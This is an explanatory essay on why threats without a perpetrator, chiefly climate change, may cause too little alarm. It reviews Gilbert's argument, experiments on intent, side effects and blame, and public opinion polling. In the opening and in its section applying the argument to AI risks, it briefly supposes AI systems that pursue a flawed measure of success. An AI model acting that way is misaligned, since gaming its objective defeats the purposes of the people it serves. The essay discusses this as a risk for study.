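# Threats without a perpetrator: weak alarm, climate change and the risks of AI

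## The claim that threats without a perpetrator cause too little alarm

An agentless threat is a danger that no person, group or machine is trying to bring about, even if people's actions cause it. Climate change is the usual example. People burn coal and oil for energy, and the warming is an unwanted by-product. Since the mid-2000s, some psychologists have argued that such threats cause too little alarm for their size because people react most strongly to enemies. If they are right, the argument should also apply to risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that arise from competition between companies or states, or from systems that pursue a flawed measure of success, without anyone wanting the damage.

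### Gilbert's essay

Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, popularised the claim in *If only gay sex caused global warming*, an essay published in the Los Angeles Times on 2 July 2006. Gilbert (2006) compared two dangers to lower Manhattan, another terrorist attack and flooding from melting ice sheets. He thought the flooding was more likely in the next few decades than another shoe bomb on an aeroplane. Yet the American government was spending billions of dollars a year to prevent terrorism and, by his account, next to nothing to prevent warming. He explained the difference by arguing that the brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks.

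Gilbert put intention first. Human beings are social animals whose survival depended on working out what other people knew, wanted and planned, so they attend to people and their purposes more than to almost anything else. But "global warming lacks a mustache", as he put it, meaning that no villain is behind it. If a dictator or an evil empire had inflicted it, Gilbert thought, fighting it would be the nation's top priority. The second feature is moral offence. Every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has a rule about the chemistry of the atmosphere, so warming does not disgust or insult anyone. Gilbert regards such emotions as the ones that get people to act (hence his title). The third is nearness in time. People have an ancient ability to duck a baseball, but their ability to anticipate a danger that has not yet appeared is, on his account, only a few million years old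 and still unreliable. Lastly, people notice sudden change and miss slow change. Los Angeles residents put up with traffic that thickened over decades, but he supposed they would have shut down the city if it had happened in a single day.

Gilbert compared anthrax with influenza to show the effect of intention. In a typical year, anthrax killed almost nobody and influenza killed between 250,000 and 500,000 people, yet people worried more about anthrax. He argued that this was because anthrax is something people do to one another, whereas influenza is a natural accident. But familiarity alone could explain the difference, since influenza comes back every year and most people who catch it recover, while the anthrax letters of 2001 were new and strange.

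In a neater example, he guessed that few Americans would remember the date if lightning had brought two airliners down on a New York skyscraper. The example removes only the attackers and keeps the deaths, the place and the suddenness the same, as an experiment would. Still, it is a guess about an event that never happened, and remembering a date is a poor measure of alarm.

Gilbert's essay is opinion journalism and reports no experiment. In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a post on his Random House blog the same day, he recalled that an editor had called to ask why people were not "freaking out" about warming. He was not sure he had ever consciously considered the question, but "the answers came quickly". The answers may still be right, but the essay rests on one large contrast, between terrorism and warming, in which all four features change together. Every fact Gilbert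 mentions about the two is therefore compatible with the view that slowness alone explains the weak response to climate change and that intention contributes nothing.

### Later versions

Gilbert has repeated the idea for almost twenty years with few changes. In *Pop!Tech*, Zuckerman (2007) reported a conference talk in which Gilbert summed up the features with the acronym PAIN (personal, abrupt, immoral and now). When Gilbert spoke in Athens in 2014, in *It's the end of the world as we know it*, he used four words beginning with I: intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. He also cited laboratory findings that people playing economic games get angry at an unfair offer from another person but do not mind the same offer from a computer, and that people say an electric shock hurts more when a person gives it than when a machine does.

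His examples from public life were weaker. He told the Athens audience that the news had spent months covering a missing airliner with some 200 people aboard, while a report that pollution had killed 7 million people in 2012 passed almost unnoticed. He attributed the difference to a person's intentions. But he also said the plane had disappeared for some mysterious reason, and a mystery can hold the public's attention whether or not anyone meant harm.

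Gilbert repeated the argument in December 2019 in an interview with NPR's Ailsa Chang, which Alabama Public Radio carried as *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*. He said that the brain is "especially attuned to threats from agents" and that climate change has "no evildoer". If the same damage were an Iranian plot, he said, the United States would be dropping nuclear bombs. Chang brought up Greta Thunberg, the teenage activist who was accusing older generations of having wronged the young, and asked whether it helped to present climate change as something that some people do to others. Gilbert replied that of course it did, and challenged her to name any other 16-year-old whose speech they would be discussing.

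That reply is evidence that Thunberg drew attention to herself and her cause, but it doesn't show whether her listeners became more alarmed about warming or did anything about it. The exchange also altered the theory a little. If a speaker can supply someone to blame, then whether climate change seems to have a perpetrator depends partly on who is describing it.

Gilbert has since sounded less sure of the remedy. In Pushkin's *Why We're Better With Some Threats Than Others* (2025), a podcast re-run of his 2024 conversation with the psychologist Laurie Santos, he stood by his diagnosis that nobody is trying to melt the polar ice and that people forgive accidents far more readily than attacks. But he doubted that naming the chief executive of Exxon had made anyone angrier at the company. He also thought the response had picked up once the heat and storms arrived, which fits his point about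 nearness in time and does not depend on there being a villain.

### How the idea spread

People who worried about human extinction were sharing the essay within three days of its publication. On 5 July 2006, James Hughes of Trinity College posted Gilbert's text to a mailing list on existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival, under the subject line "Brains tuned to respond to specific risk signals". The same day, Tyler Emerson forwarded the message to SL4, a list whose members discussed superhuman AI. Neither man added any comment, so the messages are evidence that the idea had reached this circle, but not of what its members thought of it. Gilbert had written about terrorism and the climate, and did not mention AI.

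Others repeated the claim more firmly than the evidence allowed. In January 2012, Columbia Climate School's *Evolutionary Psychology of Climate Change* said that climate change, unlike anthrax and terrorism, "lacks agency" and emerges from more nebulous interactions. It cited no test of whether this was why people worried less about it.

A rival account of the same contrast appeared within a year of the essay. In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) asked why Americans backed costly measures against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but stayed fairly indifferent to climate change. He argued that people weigh costs against benefits in a rough, intuitive way, and named four influences on the result. One is the availability heuristic, or judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.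 Another is probability neglect, in which people focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore its odds. The others are outrage and myopia, or short-sightedness about the future. Only outrage has much to do with a perpetrator. A sudden disaster that nobody intended could be as easy to recall as an attack, and could distort people's sense of the odds as much.

### Markowitz and Shariff's review

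Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff, then both at the University of Oregon, gave the claim a scholarly form in 2012 with *Climate Change and Moral Judgement*, a review article in the journal Nature Climate Change. Their question was narrower than Gilbert's. They asked why climate change fails to strike people as a moral problem, and they described six obstacles:

1. Climate change is abstract and complex, so grasping it takes effort, whereas moral intuitions come quickly.
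2. People attach little blame to unintentional action.
3. Messages that make people feel guilty about their own part in the problem provoke self-defence.
4. Uncertainty about how bad things will get leaves room for wishful thinking.
5. The issue has become a mark of political allegiance, which sets one moral tribe against another.
6. The victims live far away or in the future, and people care less about those outside their own group.

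The obstacle of unintentional action is an academic version of Gilbert's argument about the missing mustache. People judge a deliberate harm more harshly than an accidental one of the same size, and feel a stronger urge to see it put right. Nobody emits carbon dioxide in order to heat the planet, so warming looks like a regrettable side effect of ordinary life and doesn't provoke the sense of wrongdoing that might have moved people to act.

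The argument assumes that people judge intentional harm more harshly and that the public sees climate change as unintended. Markowitz and Shariff could cite experiments for the first assumption, but they admitted that nobody had yet tested the second. This gap is serious, because someone who believes that oil companies understood the danger and kept selling may clearly see a culprit. Their obstacle about guilt is also hard to reconcile with the one about blamelessness, since people who need to defend themselves against guilt must already suspect that someone is to blame. Perhaps the two obstacles hold back different people, but then neither explains the reaction of the public as a whole.

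### Agents, perpetrators and four kinds of response

Part of the difficulty is what the terms mean. An agent is anything that has aims and acts on them, such as a person, a company, a state or, on some views, a machine. To intend a result is to aim at it. A side-effect harm is one that an agent foresees or could foresee but does not aim at. For example, a commuter who drives to work intends to arrive but does not intend the exhaust fumes, even if she knows about them. A perpetrator is an identifiable agent whom people see as intending a harm or knowingly causing it.

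By these definitions, an agentless threat can still have a perpetrator in some people's eyes. Nobody is trying to warm the planet, but many people think somebody is knowingly doing it. Gilbert observed in his podcast conversation that when an oil tanker runs aground and wildlife starts to die, the public rises up against the company, which certainly did not mean to lose its oil. So his theory can be read strictly, to mean that people need an enemy before they will respond, or more loosely, to mean that a culprit is enough. The tanker example is evidence against the strict reading. On the looser reading, climate change does not obviously lack what people need in order to respond.

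The word "respond" hides just as much. Gilbert wrote that people are "less worried" about warming, that it does not put their brains "on orange alert", that it is not the nation's "top priority", and that the government spends almost nothing on it. These are four different outcomes:

- **Alarm** is an emotional sense of urgency about a threat.
- **Concern** is saying, when asked, that a problem is serious or worrying.
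- **Priority** is how high people rank a problem against others.
- **Action** is what they or their governments do about it.

Concern, alarm and action do not always occur together. In Athens, Gilbert granted that warming makes people worried and concerned, but complained that it does not make them feel disgusted or insulted. By his account, they are concerned but not alarmed. Someone may tell a pollster that climate change is very serious and then vote on the price of petrol. A government may spend heavily on a danger that its citizens hardly think about. Evidence about one of these outcomes is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a poll in which most people call a problem serious neither refutes nor supports Gilbert until somebody measures their alarm.

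### The argument applied to AI

With these terms in hand, the argument about AI runs as follows:

1. Some serious AI risks have no perpetrator.
2. Threats without a perpetrator alarm people less than equal threats with one.
3. Climate change shows this at the scale of whole societies.
4. Weak alarm means weak policy.

The conclusion is that governments will do too little about those AI risks. Each premise could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

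Some AI risks are candidates for the first premise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert judgment) with 272 participants, included "competitive dynamics" among the risks to be rated. Developers or states race to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. No one in such a race wants the accident. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, is another candidate. The premise fails if the public sees the companies in the race as knowingly causing the danger, or treats the machine itself as the villain.

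The premise about alarm compares equal threats, so the two have to match in deaths, likelihood, speed and familiarity. Anthrax and influenza do not. The premise would be false if intent made people blame more without making them fear more. Gilbert opened his Athens talk with a case that fits the premise badly. In 1896 Londoners founded a society to prevent premature burial, and campaigners wrote editorials and lobbied for extremely expensive legislation, although premature burial almost never happened. He told the story to show that people exaggerate small threats. But the threat also caused a good deal of alarm without a perpetrator, since premature burial, as he described it, was a mistake by doctors who could not reliably tell the nearly dead from the dead.

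Climate change is in the argument to show that an effect found in the laboratory also matters in politics. If the public response to warming is stronger than Gilbert supposed, or is weak because of cost, distance or party loyalty, intent may still affect individual judgment, but nobody will have shown that it governs how a society treats a large danger. A weak response to the risks of AI could also have other causes. PauseAI, a campaign group, blames cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information conflicts with what they already believe, for instance that technology is easy to control or that clever people are in charge.

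Gilbert himself gave an example of how policy can work without alarm. Many Americans save for retirement, he told Santos, because employers withhold part of their pay, and hardly any would save if it depended on persuasion. He concluded that fixing the climate was more a task for politics than for psychology. Sunstein, too, expected Americans to support significant climate measures if the costs looked acceptably low, which requires no alarm. Strong alarm also does not guarantee good policy. Gilbert's standard example of a threat that people take seriously is the attack of 11 September, and the response he cites is the United States' invasion of a country.

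## How a perpetrator changes the judgment of a harm

The argument about alarm compares equal threats, one with a perpetrator and one without. Real dangers never match so neatly, but a psychologist can write a story in which the damage stays the same and only the cause changes. Suppose that a town loses its water supply and suffers the same losses in each of four versions:

1. **Nature:** a drought dries up the river.
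2. **Accident:** a farmer digging a ditch diverts the river without realising it.
3. **Foreseen side effect:** a mine diverts the river for its own use. The owners know that the town will go short, and they have no wish for that, but they go ahead.
4. **Intended harm:** somebody diverts the river in order to leave the town without water.

Gilbert contrasts the top step of this ladder with all the steps below it, but climate change has no fixed place on those lower steps. It resembles the drought to someone who thinks the warming is natural, the farmer's ditch to someone who thinks nobody could have known better, and the mine to someone who thinks oil companies knew what they were doing. Researchers have usually tested one step at a time, with different stories and scales, so their results are better evidence of the direction of each step's effect than of which effect is largest.

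### Nature and human accident

Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, ran four experiments on how people evaluate natural and human hazards. Participants judged the same bad outcome, such as a given number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Because the experiments compared human causes with natural ones, they are not evidence about the effect of malice.

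Siegrist and Sütterlin attributed the difference to affect, the quick good or bad feeling that a thing evokes. Statistically, participants' feelings in the situation fully accounted for how badly they rated the outcome. This supports Gilbert's case, because a bad feeling is closer to alarm than a judgment of guilt is. But when the same researchers gave people identical risk information about nuclear and solar power, people evaluated nuclear power more negatively. Humans build both, and neither has a villain, so a hazard can evidently evoke bad feelings because of its associations, without any difference in who is behind it.

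Rudski, Osei and colleagues covered a wider range of harms in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* (2011). They gave 185 people, mostly undergraduates, ten pairs of misfortunes. Both events in a pair ended in the same injury or loss, but one had a natural cause and the other an artificial one. Participants said on a five-point scale which event was scarier, more dangerous, more likely, more unfair and worse, and which they would rather suffer. The table shows how many people leaned towards each event on two of these questions, for five of the pairs. The rest saw no difference or gave no answer.

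| Harm | Natural cause | Artificial cause | Would rather suffer: natural / artificial | Scarier: natural / artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 elderly people die | heat wave | carbon monoxide | 79 / 31 | 16 / 148 |
| Town evacuates | volcano | power plant accident | 115 / 9 | 26 / 112 |
| Puncture wound | dog bite | stabbing | 114 / 26 | 21 / 140 |
| Electrical burns | lightning | downed power line | 86 / 28 | 127 / 27 |
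| Lung cancer | genes | smoking | 81 / 44 | 122 / 17 |

More people preferred the natural version in all ten pairs, while more people found the artificial version scarier in eight pairs and more dangerous in nine. Scariness is about the closest measure of alarm in these experiments, so the result supports the idea that a human cause makes a hazard more frightening. The exceptions were lightning and inherited cancer. People found these scarier than the artificial versions but still preferred them, so preference is a poor guide to what frightens people.

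The two versions in each pair are also not always the same distance apart on the ladder. A stabbing is an intended harm, a power plant accident is an accident, and smoking is something that victims do to themselves. To test whether blame explained the preference, Rudski and colleagues asked another 91 people about responsibility and outrage. In nine of the ten pairs these people held a perpetrator more responsible for the artificial version, and in seven they felt more outrage at it. But a wider gap in responsibility did not reliably go with a stronger preference (the correlation was only 0.17), and a preference for the natural version remained after the researchers allowed for responsibility and outrage. Ten pairs are too few for a strong test, but the result suggests that people favour nature as such, apart from any wish to avoid a culprit.

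*Natural disaster survivors still believe in nature’s benevolence* (Miller, 2025) provides some independent evidence for this. It describes research in which Americans generally believed that nature is inherently good, and people who had lived through natural disasters believed it just as strongly. If people judge natural hazards more leniently, then part of the apparent effect of a missing perpetrator is due to naturalness. Only people who think climate change is natural would judge it more leniently for this reason. More people may judge its consequences that way, though, since someone who accepts that emissions warm the planet may still think of a particular heat wave as natural weather.

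The discount does not appear in every comparison. In *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards* (Axelrod, McDaniels and Slovic, 1999), 68 people rated the danger that 5 natural and 28 technological hazards pose to the natural environment, and the two sets had about the same average rating. This does not contradict the experiment with the birds, because the hazards were not matched for damage. But the public also encounters hazards that differ in many ways, as an earthquake and a chemical plant do, so a human cause may raise a hazard's rating without producing an overall difference between natural and technological hazards.

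### Accident and intent

*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) describes the best-known experiments on intent. The two psychologists reported that people judge the same damage to be larger when somebody intended it, and they called this effect harm magnification.

In their first study, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost his employees part of their pay. In one version he had made a mistake, and in the other he had invested badly on purpose so that the employees would work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but people who read that he had done it on purpose rated the harm 39 per cent larger, on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

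This alone does not show that anyone made an error. Employees who learn that their boss cut their pay deliberately lose their trust in him as well as the money, and a reader may reasonably count that as additional harm. Ames and Fiske used a stricter test in two further studies, asking participants to judge a sum of money with a known total. Participants read about a town with a severe water shortage and then saw its losses in quick succession, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. Their only task was to estimate the total.

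The true figure was $2,862. Scientific American gives the results for 55 people. Those who thought a man had diverted the river by accident estimated $2,753 on average, which is nearly right. Those who thought he had done it on purpose estimated $5,120, which is 79 per cent too high.

*Intent to Harm*, a summary from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, instead describes the comparison as one between a drought and a deliberate diversion. If the alternative was a drought, the experiment compared the bottom step of the ladder with the top, and nobody can tell how much of the excess came from intent and how much from a person being involved at all. There were two such studies, so both descriptions may be correct.

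Ames and Fiske tried to eliminate the excess, but it remained when they paid people for accuracy. They also provided a separate space for punitive damages, the extra money that a court can order a wrongdoer to pay as punishment. People who were angry with the man could have punished him there, but they still inflated the sum. Courts assume that jurors can work out what a victim lost without mixing in their opinion of the culprit, and this result is evidence that they find it hard.

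The inflation depends on guesswork. The amounts went by too fast for participants to add them properly, and someone with a calculator and an itemised bill would presumably get the right total whatever the man had intended. The result therefore implies less about official damage estimates, which come from people with time and records, than about public opinion, since most people are guessing when they think about what a disaster costs.

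Why intent has this effect is less certain. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* reports that the motive to blame "fully mediated" the effect. Once Ames and Fiske allowed for how much each participant wanted to blame the wrongdoer, knowing that the harm was intentional made no detectable further difference. They think that people exaggerate the damage to build a case against the wrongdoer. But mediation is a pattern of correlations, and it would look much the same if people first saw the damage as larger and then wanted to blame the wrongdoer more as a result.

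Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, looked for the motive more directly with methods from animal research, where scientists infer what an animal wants from what it chooses and how hard it works. Participants who had read about an intentional harm chose to blame, condemn and punish over other appealing tasks more often than those who had read about an unintentional one. A second experiment measured how persistently people blamed, based on their effort, their rate and how long they kept going. These results are good evidence that intent makes people want to blame, but weaker evidence that wanting to blame makes them judge the harm to be greater.

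If people overestimate a harm because they want to blame someone, the perpetrator need not have intended it. Gross carelessness or callousness also makes people want to blame someone, and might lead them to overestimate the damage in the same way. The chief executive in the first study was not much of a villain, since he hoped that the pay cut would improve the company's profits.

Other researchers have found that intent changes the perceived harm when no money is involved. Scientific American describes experiments by a group from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania in which people read about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose nurse cuts off her food supply. People who read that the nurse did it intentionally thought Ann had more mental faculties than people who read that it was unintentional, so intent apparently made her seem more capable of suffering.

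*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports a larger experiment, in which Black and White participants judged someone who had taken up another group's culture. Perceived harm averaged 4.49 when the person had bad intentions and 2.32 when the person had good ones. When participants were told nothing about the intentions, the average was 2.99, so they did not assume the worst. However, this kind of harm is partly insult, so intent may have changed the harm itself as well as the perception of it.

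### Worse acts and larger damage

Someone can consistently think that a deliberate act is more wrong than an accident but does no more damage. Judging wrongness involves judging the person who acted, so it is not irrational to consider intent. But a government that misjudges the damage misjudges the size of the problem, and will spend money in the wrong places.

In a study by Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 members of the public without a law degree read stories in which one person hurt another, on purpose or by accident. Each participant rated from 1 to 9 how wrong the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how harmful it was. The effect of intent was measured as eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that goes with a given factor,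 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.78 for wrongness, 0.87 for punishment and 0.51 for harm. Intent had the most effect on the judgments it ought to influence, wrongness and punishment, but its effect on perceived harm was still large.

Legal experience did not remove the effect. Judges, attorneys and members of the public all rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones. The three groups gave similar ratings to intentional harms, but the judges and attorneys rated accidental harms as less severe than the public did. Baez and colleagues describe the legal experts as less biased in their response to accidents. But the damage was equivalent in the two kinds of story, and the experts' ratings were further apart, so they look more biased by the standard of harm magnification.

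Nobody knows the correct severity of an accidental death on a scale from 1 to 9, so participants may have exaggerated the intentional harms, played down the accidents, or read "how harmful was the action" as a question about the action itself. The water-shortage totals are more informative, despite the small sample, because they have a right answer. Participants estimated the total accurately when the harm was accidental but not when it was deliberate.

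A more recent experiment shows how far punishment can diverge from sympathy. Camara, Sel and Hanel (2025), in *When empathy leads to aggression*, showed 110 people, mostly students at the University of Essex, brief sequences of pictures in which somebody injured a person or damaged an object. The table gives participants' average ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Sorry for the victim or object | Meanness of the perpetrator | Punishment |
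|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate injury to a person | 62 | 69 | 55 |
| Accidental injury to a person | 44 | 26 | 21 |
| Deliberate damage to an object | 32 | 42 | 37 |

People wanted harsher punishment for someone who broke an object on purpose than for someone who hurt a person by accident, even though they felt sorrier for the injured person. Intent raised sympathy for a human victim by about two-fifths but multiplied punishment by two and a half. These figures need some caution because the researchers did not publish their analysis plan before collecting the data. Participants also mistook about a quarter of the accidents for deliberate acts, which would tend to make the measured gap too small.

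Blame follows intent, much as punishment does. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) gave 623 people stories that combined a neutral or bad intention with a neutral or bad outcome. Ratings of intention predicted blame with a standardised weight of 0.70, against 0.26 for ratings of the outcome. On those weights, someone who tries to do harm and fails will usually attract more blame than someone who does harm by accident. The review *Partisan Animosity as Blame* concludes that people across cultures blame intentional violations more than unintentional ones for several kinds of moral offence. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026), a close replication, found that the weight of intent varies a little from one kind of offence to another.

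Sympathy for victims can still produce a strong reaction when nobody meant any harm. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* reports that the outcome of an accident affects how much people want to punish more than how wrong they think the act was. When the researchers told participants to share the victim's pain, participants punished the accidental wrongdoer more but did not judge the act to be more wrong. An account of alarm therefore needs to include sympathy for victims as well as reactions to perpetrators.

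### Side effects that somebody foresaw

So far the comparison has been between people who meant to do harm and people who did it without knowing. Many of those who contribute to climate change fall between the two, because they know roughly what emissions do but have another aim. The philosopher Joshua Knobe devised the standard experiment on such cases.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, described a company chairman who decides to start a new programme. He believes that it will make a lot of money and have a side effect he does not care about at all. The side effect harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. Everything turns out as he expected. The two versions are otherwise the same, including the chairman's knowledge, motive and indifference.

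By the usual definition, the chairman intends neither result, because he aims at neither. But when Knobe asked ordinary people, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. Knobe took this to mean that moral considerations affect how people use the word "intentionally". Whether people call a result intentional seems to depend partly on whether they think it is bad.

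Markowitz and Shariff listed the claim that side effects escape blame among their obstacles to seeing climate change as a moral problem. Knobe's result casts doubt on that claim. In his story, a man harms the environment for profit without wanting to harm it, and four out of five people called the harm intentional. If people saw the energy industry the same way, warming would have a perpetrator.

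The percentage varies, however. *Intensity of Caring About an Action’s Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor’s Intentions* reports a version in which 81 people judged both stories. The asymmetry remained, but only 35.8 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, compared with 8.6 per cent who said he had helped it intentionally. Judging both stories may have made participants more careful to be consistent. The researchers also asked how much people cared about various matters, including environmental protection, because they thought such caring affects whether a side effect looks intentional. If so, the people who care least about the environment would be the least likely to see a culprit in climate change.

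Adams and Steadman, two critics to whom Knobe replied, accepted that people give these answers but were less sure what the answers show. A participant who thinks the chairman is disgraceful but is asked only about intention may say "intentionally" to condemn him. "Help" and "harm" are also not exact opposites, since helping someone normally involves wanting to, while a person can harm someone without wanting to. These doubts matter less for the argument about alarm than they do in philosophy, because even if participants were only expressing disapproval, they disapproved of a man for a side effect.

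The chairman's open indifference may account for some of that disapproval. In the version in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008), the vice-president tells him that the programme will harm the environment, and he replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment". Few executives say this aloud, and one who expressed regret, paid for some of the damage or doubted the forecast would be a less obvious target for disapproval.

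People judge a harm somewhat less harshly when it is a side effect than when somebody inflicts it directly. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports two preregistered replications of an experiment by Royzman and Baron, one with 46 students in Hong Kong and the other with 314 Americans online. Participants judged actions that cause harm as a by-product to be more moral than actions that cause it directly. The difference was 0.46 to 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 in the original experiment.

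Responses to the trolley problem, a set of thought experiments in which one person's death saves several others, show a similar difference. People are more willing to divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person than to push somebody off a footbridge to stop it. *Beyond Trolleyology* explains that the death is a side effect of diverting the trolley, whereas the person who pushes uses the victim as a means. But pushing also involves bodily force. When researchers modified the dilemmas to separate the two factors, participants found the harm least acceptable when it was both intended and caused by bodily force. The contrast between the two classic cases therefore overstates the effect of intent alone.

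Even the distinction between a side effect and an accident is unclear. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* notes that people also blame someone for harm he did not foresee if they believe he could or should have foreseen it. If the neighbours had warned the farmer with the ditch, people might judge him much like the owners of the mine.

Knobe's chairman has control that an ordinary motorist lacks. He is told exactly what will happen, can prevent it by saying no, and causes the damage by his decision alone. A motorist's exhaust makes no noticeable difference to the climate, and nobody tells her the consequences before she drives. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people might judge an oil company than of how they judge a population that burns oil. Similarly, an AI company that releases a system it believes to be dangerous resembles the chairman, but no one has such control over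 a race between many companies, each of which would release its system a little later if the others did.

### From small, finished harms to large threats

Nearly all the harms in these experiments are small and are over by the time participants hear about them. Somebody has lost pay or suffered a burn, and participants learn who or what caused it. They never have to judge whether the harm will happen, which is often the main thing people disagree about with a future threat.

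The experiment on paired hazards is one of the few with evidence about how likely people think a harm is. Rudski and colleagues found no consistent pattern. People thought the artificial version more likely in five pairs and the natural version more likely in four. People with a stronger preference for natural hazards did not think the artificial ones more likely either. A human cause made most of the hazards scarier without consistently making them seem more likely. An intended threat might be different, since an enemy who fails can try again, but none of these experiments tested that.

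Intent may also matter less when the harm is larger. In further studies, Li and colleagues varied how severe the outcome was and whether it happened to the participant or to someone else. When participants judged harm to another person, intention predicted blame less strongly if the outcome was severe. When they imagined the harm happening to themselves, the outcome mattered more than the intention. A danger to a whole society is severe and also threatens the person judging it, so intent should matter less than it did in the stories about minor harms to other people.

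A perpetrator can also seem less guilty when he harms more people. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* reports an experiment about an investment counsellor whose misconduct cost each of his clients $2,500. Participants thought the counsellor was guiltier, and the loss more painful, when he had harmed one client than when he had harmed five. Outrage at a perpetrator who threatens millions may therefore not be proportional to the number of people threatened.

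These studies also measured judgments made within minutes of reading a story. They did not track whether participants kept worrying, changed their vote or accepted a higher tax. The wrongdoer was human in all of them, so they do not show how people judge a machine.

In the Association for Psychological Science summary, Ames and Fiske nevertheless suggest that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks, partly because intent makes harms look larger, and that some of the money might do more good against global warming or malnutrition. The mechanism is plausible, but the effect is too small to be the main explanation for the spending gap Gilbert described. In the adding task, intent nearly doubled the estimated damage. Even if every government decision contained an error of that size, it would not explain why one problem gets a large budget and another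 gets almost nothing.

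## Whether the missing perpetrator explains the response to climate change

Gilbert assumed that the public responds weakly to climate change, but only some kinds of response are weak. A missing perpetrator can explain only those.

### How weak the response is

Most people tell pollsters that climate change is a serious threat. In Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats*, which covers 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 67 per cent of adults called climate change a major threat to their country. The figures were 69 per cent for terrorism, 70 per cent for the state of the world economy and 60 per cent for infectious disease. Terrorism is the only one of the four with an obvious perpetrator, and its figure was only two percentage points higher than that for climate change.

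In a 2018 Pew survey of 27,612 people in 26 countries, climate change ranked as the top threat in 13 countries and the Islamic State militant group in eight, according to *Climate change seen as top threat but US power a growing worry* (2019). In 2025, climate change was the top threat in none. The two surveys listed different threats, so the rankings are not strictly comparable, but concern has also fallen in many rich countries since 2022. Pew Research Center's *Global climate change as a threat* (2025) reports that it fell by 11 percentage points in Greece, Italy and the Netherlands.

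These figures contradict the claim that people disregard threats without an enemy. They are weaker evidence against Gilbert's own claim, which was about how alarmed people are relative to the danger. He thought warming was much more dangerous than terrorism. If he was right, people who worry equally about both still worry too little about warming. Opinion polls do not measure how dangerous each one is.

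People also say they would pay to fight warming. Gallup interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for its World Poll in 2021 and 2022. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. It is easy to promise money in an interview, but in a separate American sample, those who said they would contribute gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not.

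Worry is the closest thing to alarm that pollsters regularly measure. Yale and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of the 1,068 American adults interviewed in April 2026 were at least somewhat worried about global warming, but only 29 per cent were very worried. It also found that 69 per cent rarely or never discussed it with family and friends. So most Americans are concerned and a minority seem alarmed, which is roughly what Gilbert described. But to judge whether 29 per cent is low, one would also need to know how many people would be very worried about an enemy who threatened the same damage.

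Climate change does worse when people compare it with other problems. In April 2026, Pew asked Americans how big a problem each of 13 national issues was. Climate change came ninth, with 39 per cent calling it a very big problem, almost the same share as in November 2016. The table gives some of the results from Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). Each party's figure includes people who lean towards it.

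| Issue | All adults calling it a very big problem | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 66% | 55% | 74% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 62% | 66% |
| Violent crime | 47% | 55% | 38% |
| Climate change | 39% | 14% | 63% |
| International terrorism | 38% | 46% | 29% |
| Domestic terrorism | 36% | 39% | 33% |

Malice does not explain this ranking. Violent crime and terrorism have perpetrators who intend harm, yet fewer people called them very big problems than said the same of inflation or the deficit. Voters may blame politicians for rising prices, but few are likely to think that anyone raises prices to hurt them.

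Voters also seldom treat climate change as decisive. Yale and George Mason University found that in April 2026, 49 per cent of registered voters thought global warming should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. But 59 per cent said a congressional candidate's position on renewable energy would not decide their vote. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes climate change as in the background of that year's elections, behind issues including prices, conflict in the Middle East and AI.

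Climate policy falls short of the goals governments set for themselves. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. The United Nations Environment Programme now expects about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges in full, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Those pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the most ambitious path the agency still considers possible requires a cut of 45 per cent.

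Many people are therefore concerned about climate change, but they give it only middling priority, and policy falls far short. Gilbert's theory is about how a threat produces a feeling, but much of the shortfall arises later, between that feeling and government action. More alarm might reduce the shortfall, but only if weak alarm causes it.

### The study of the 2017 hurricanes

In *The climate change beliefs fallacy*, Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2020) compared how the hurricanes of 2017 were judged by people who thought human activities cause climate change and by people who thought natural processes do. People who blamed human activities thought the hurricanes had worse consequences and caused more suffering. The paper treats this as an error in reasoning, because the suffering depends on the damage and not on what caused the storm.

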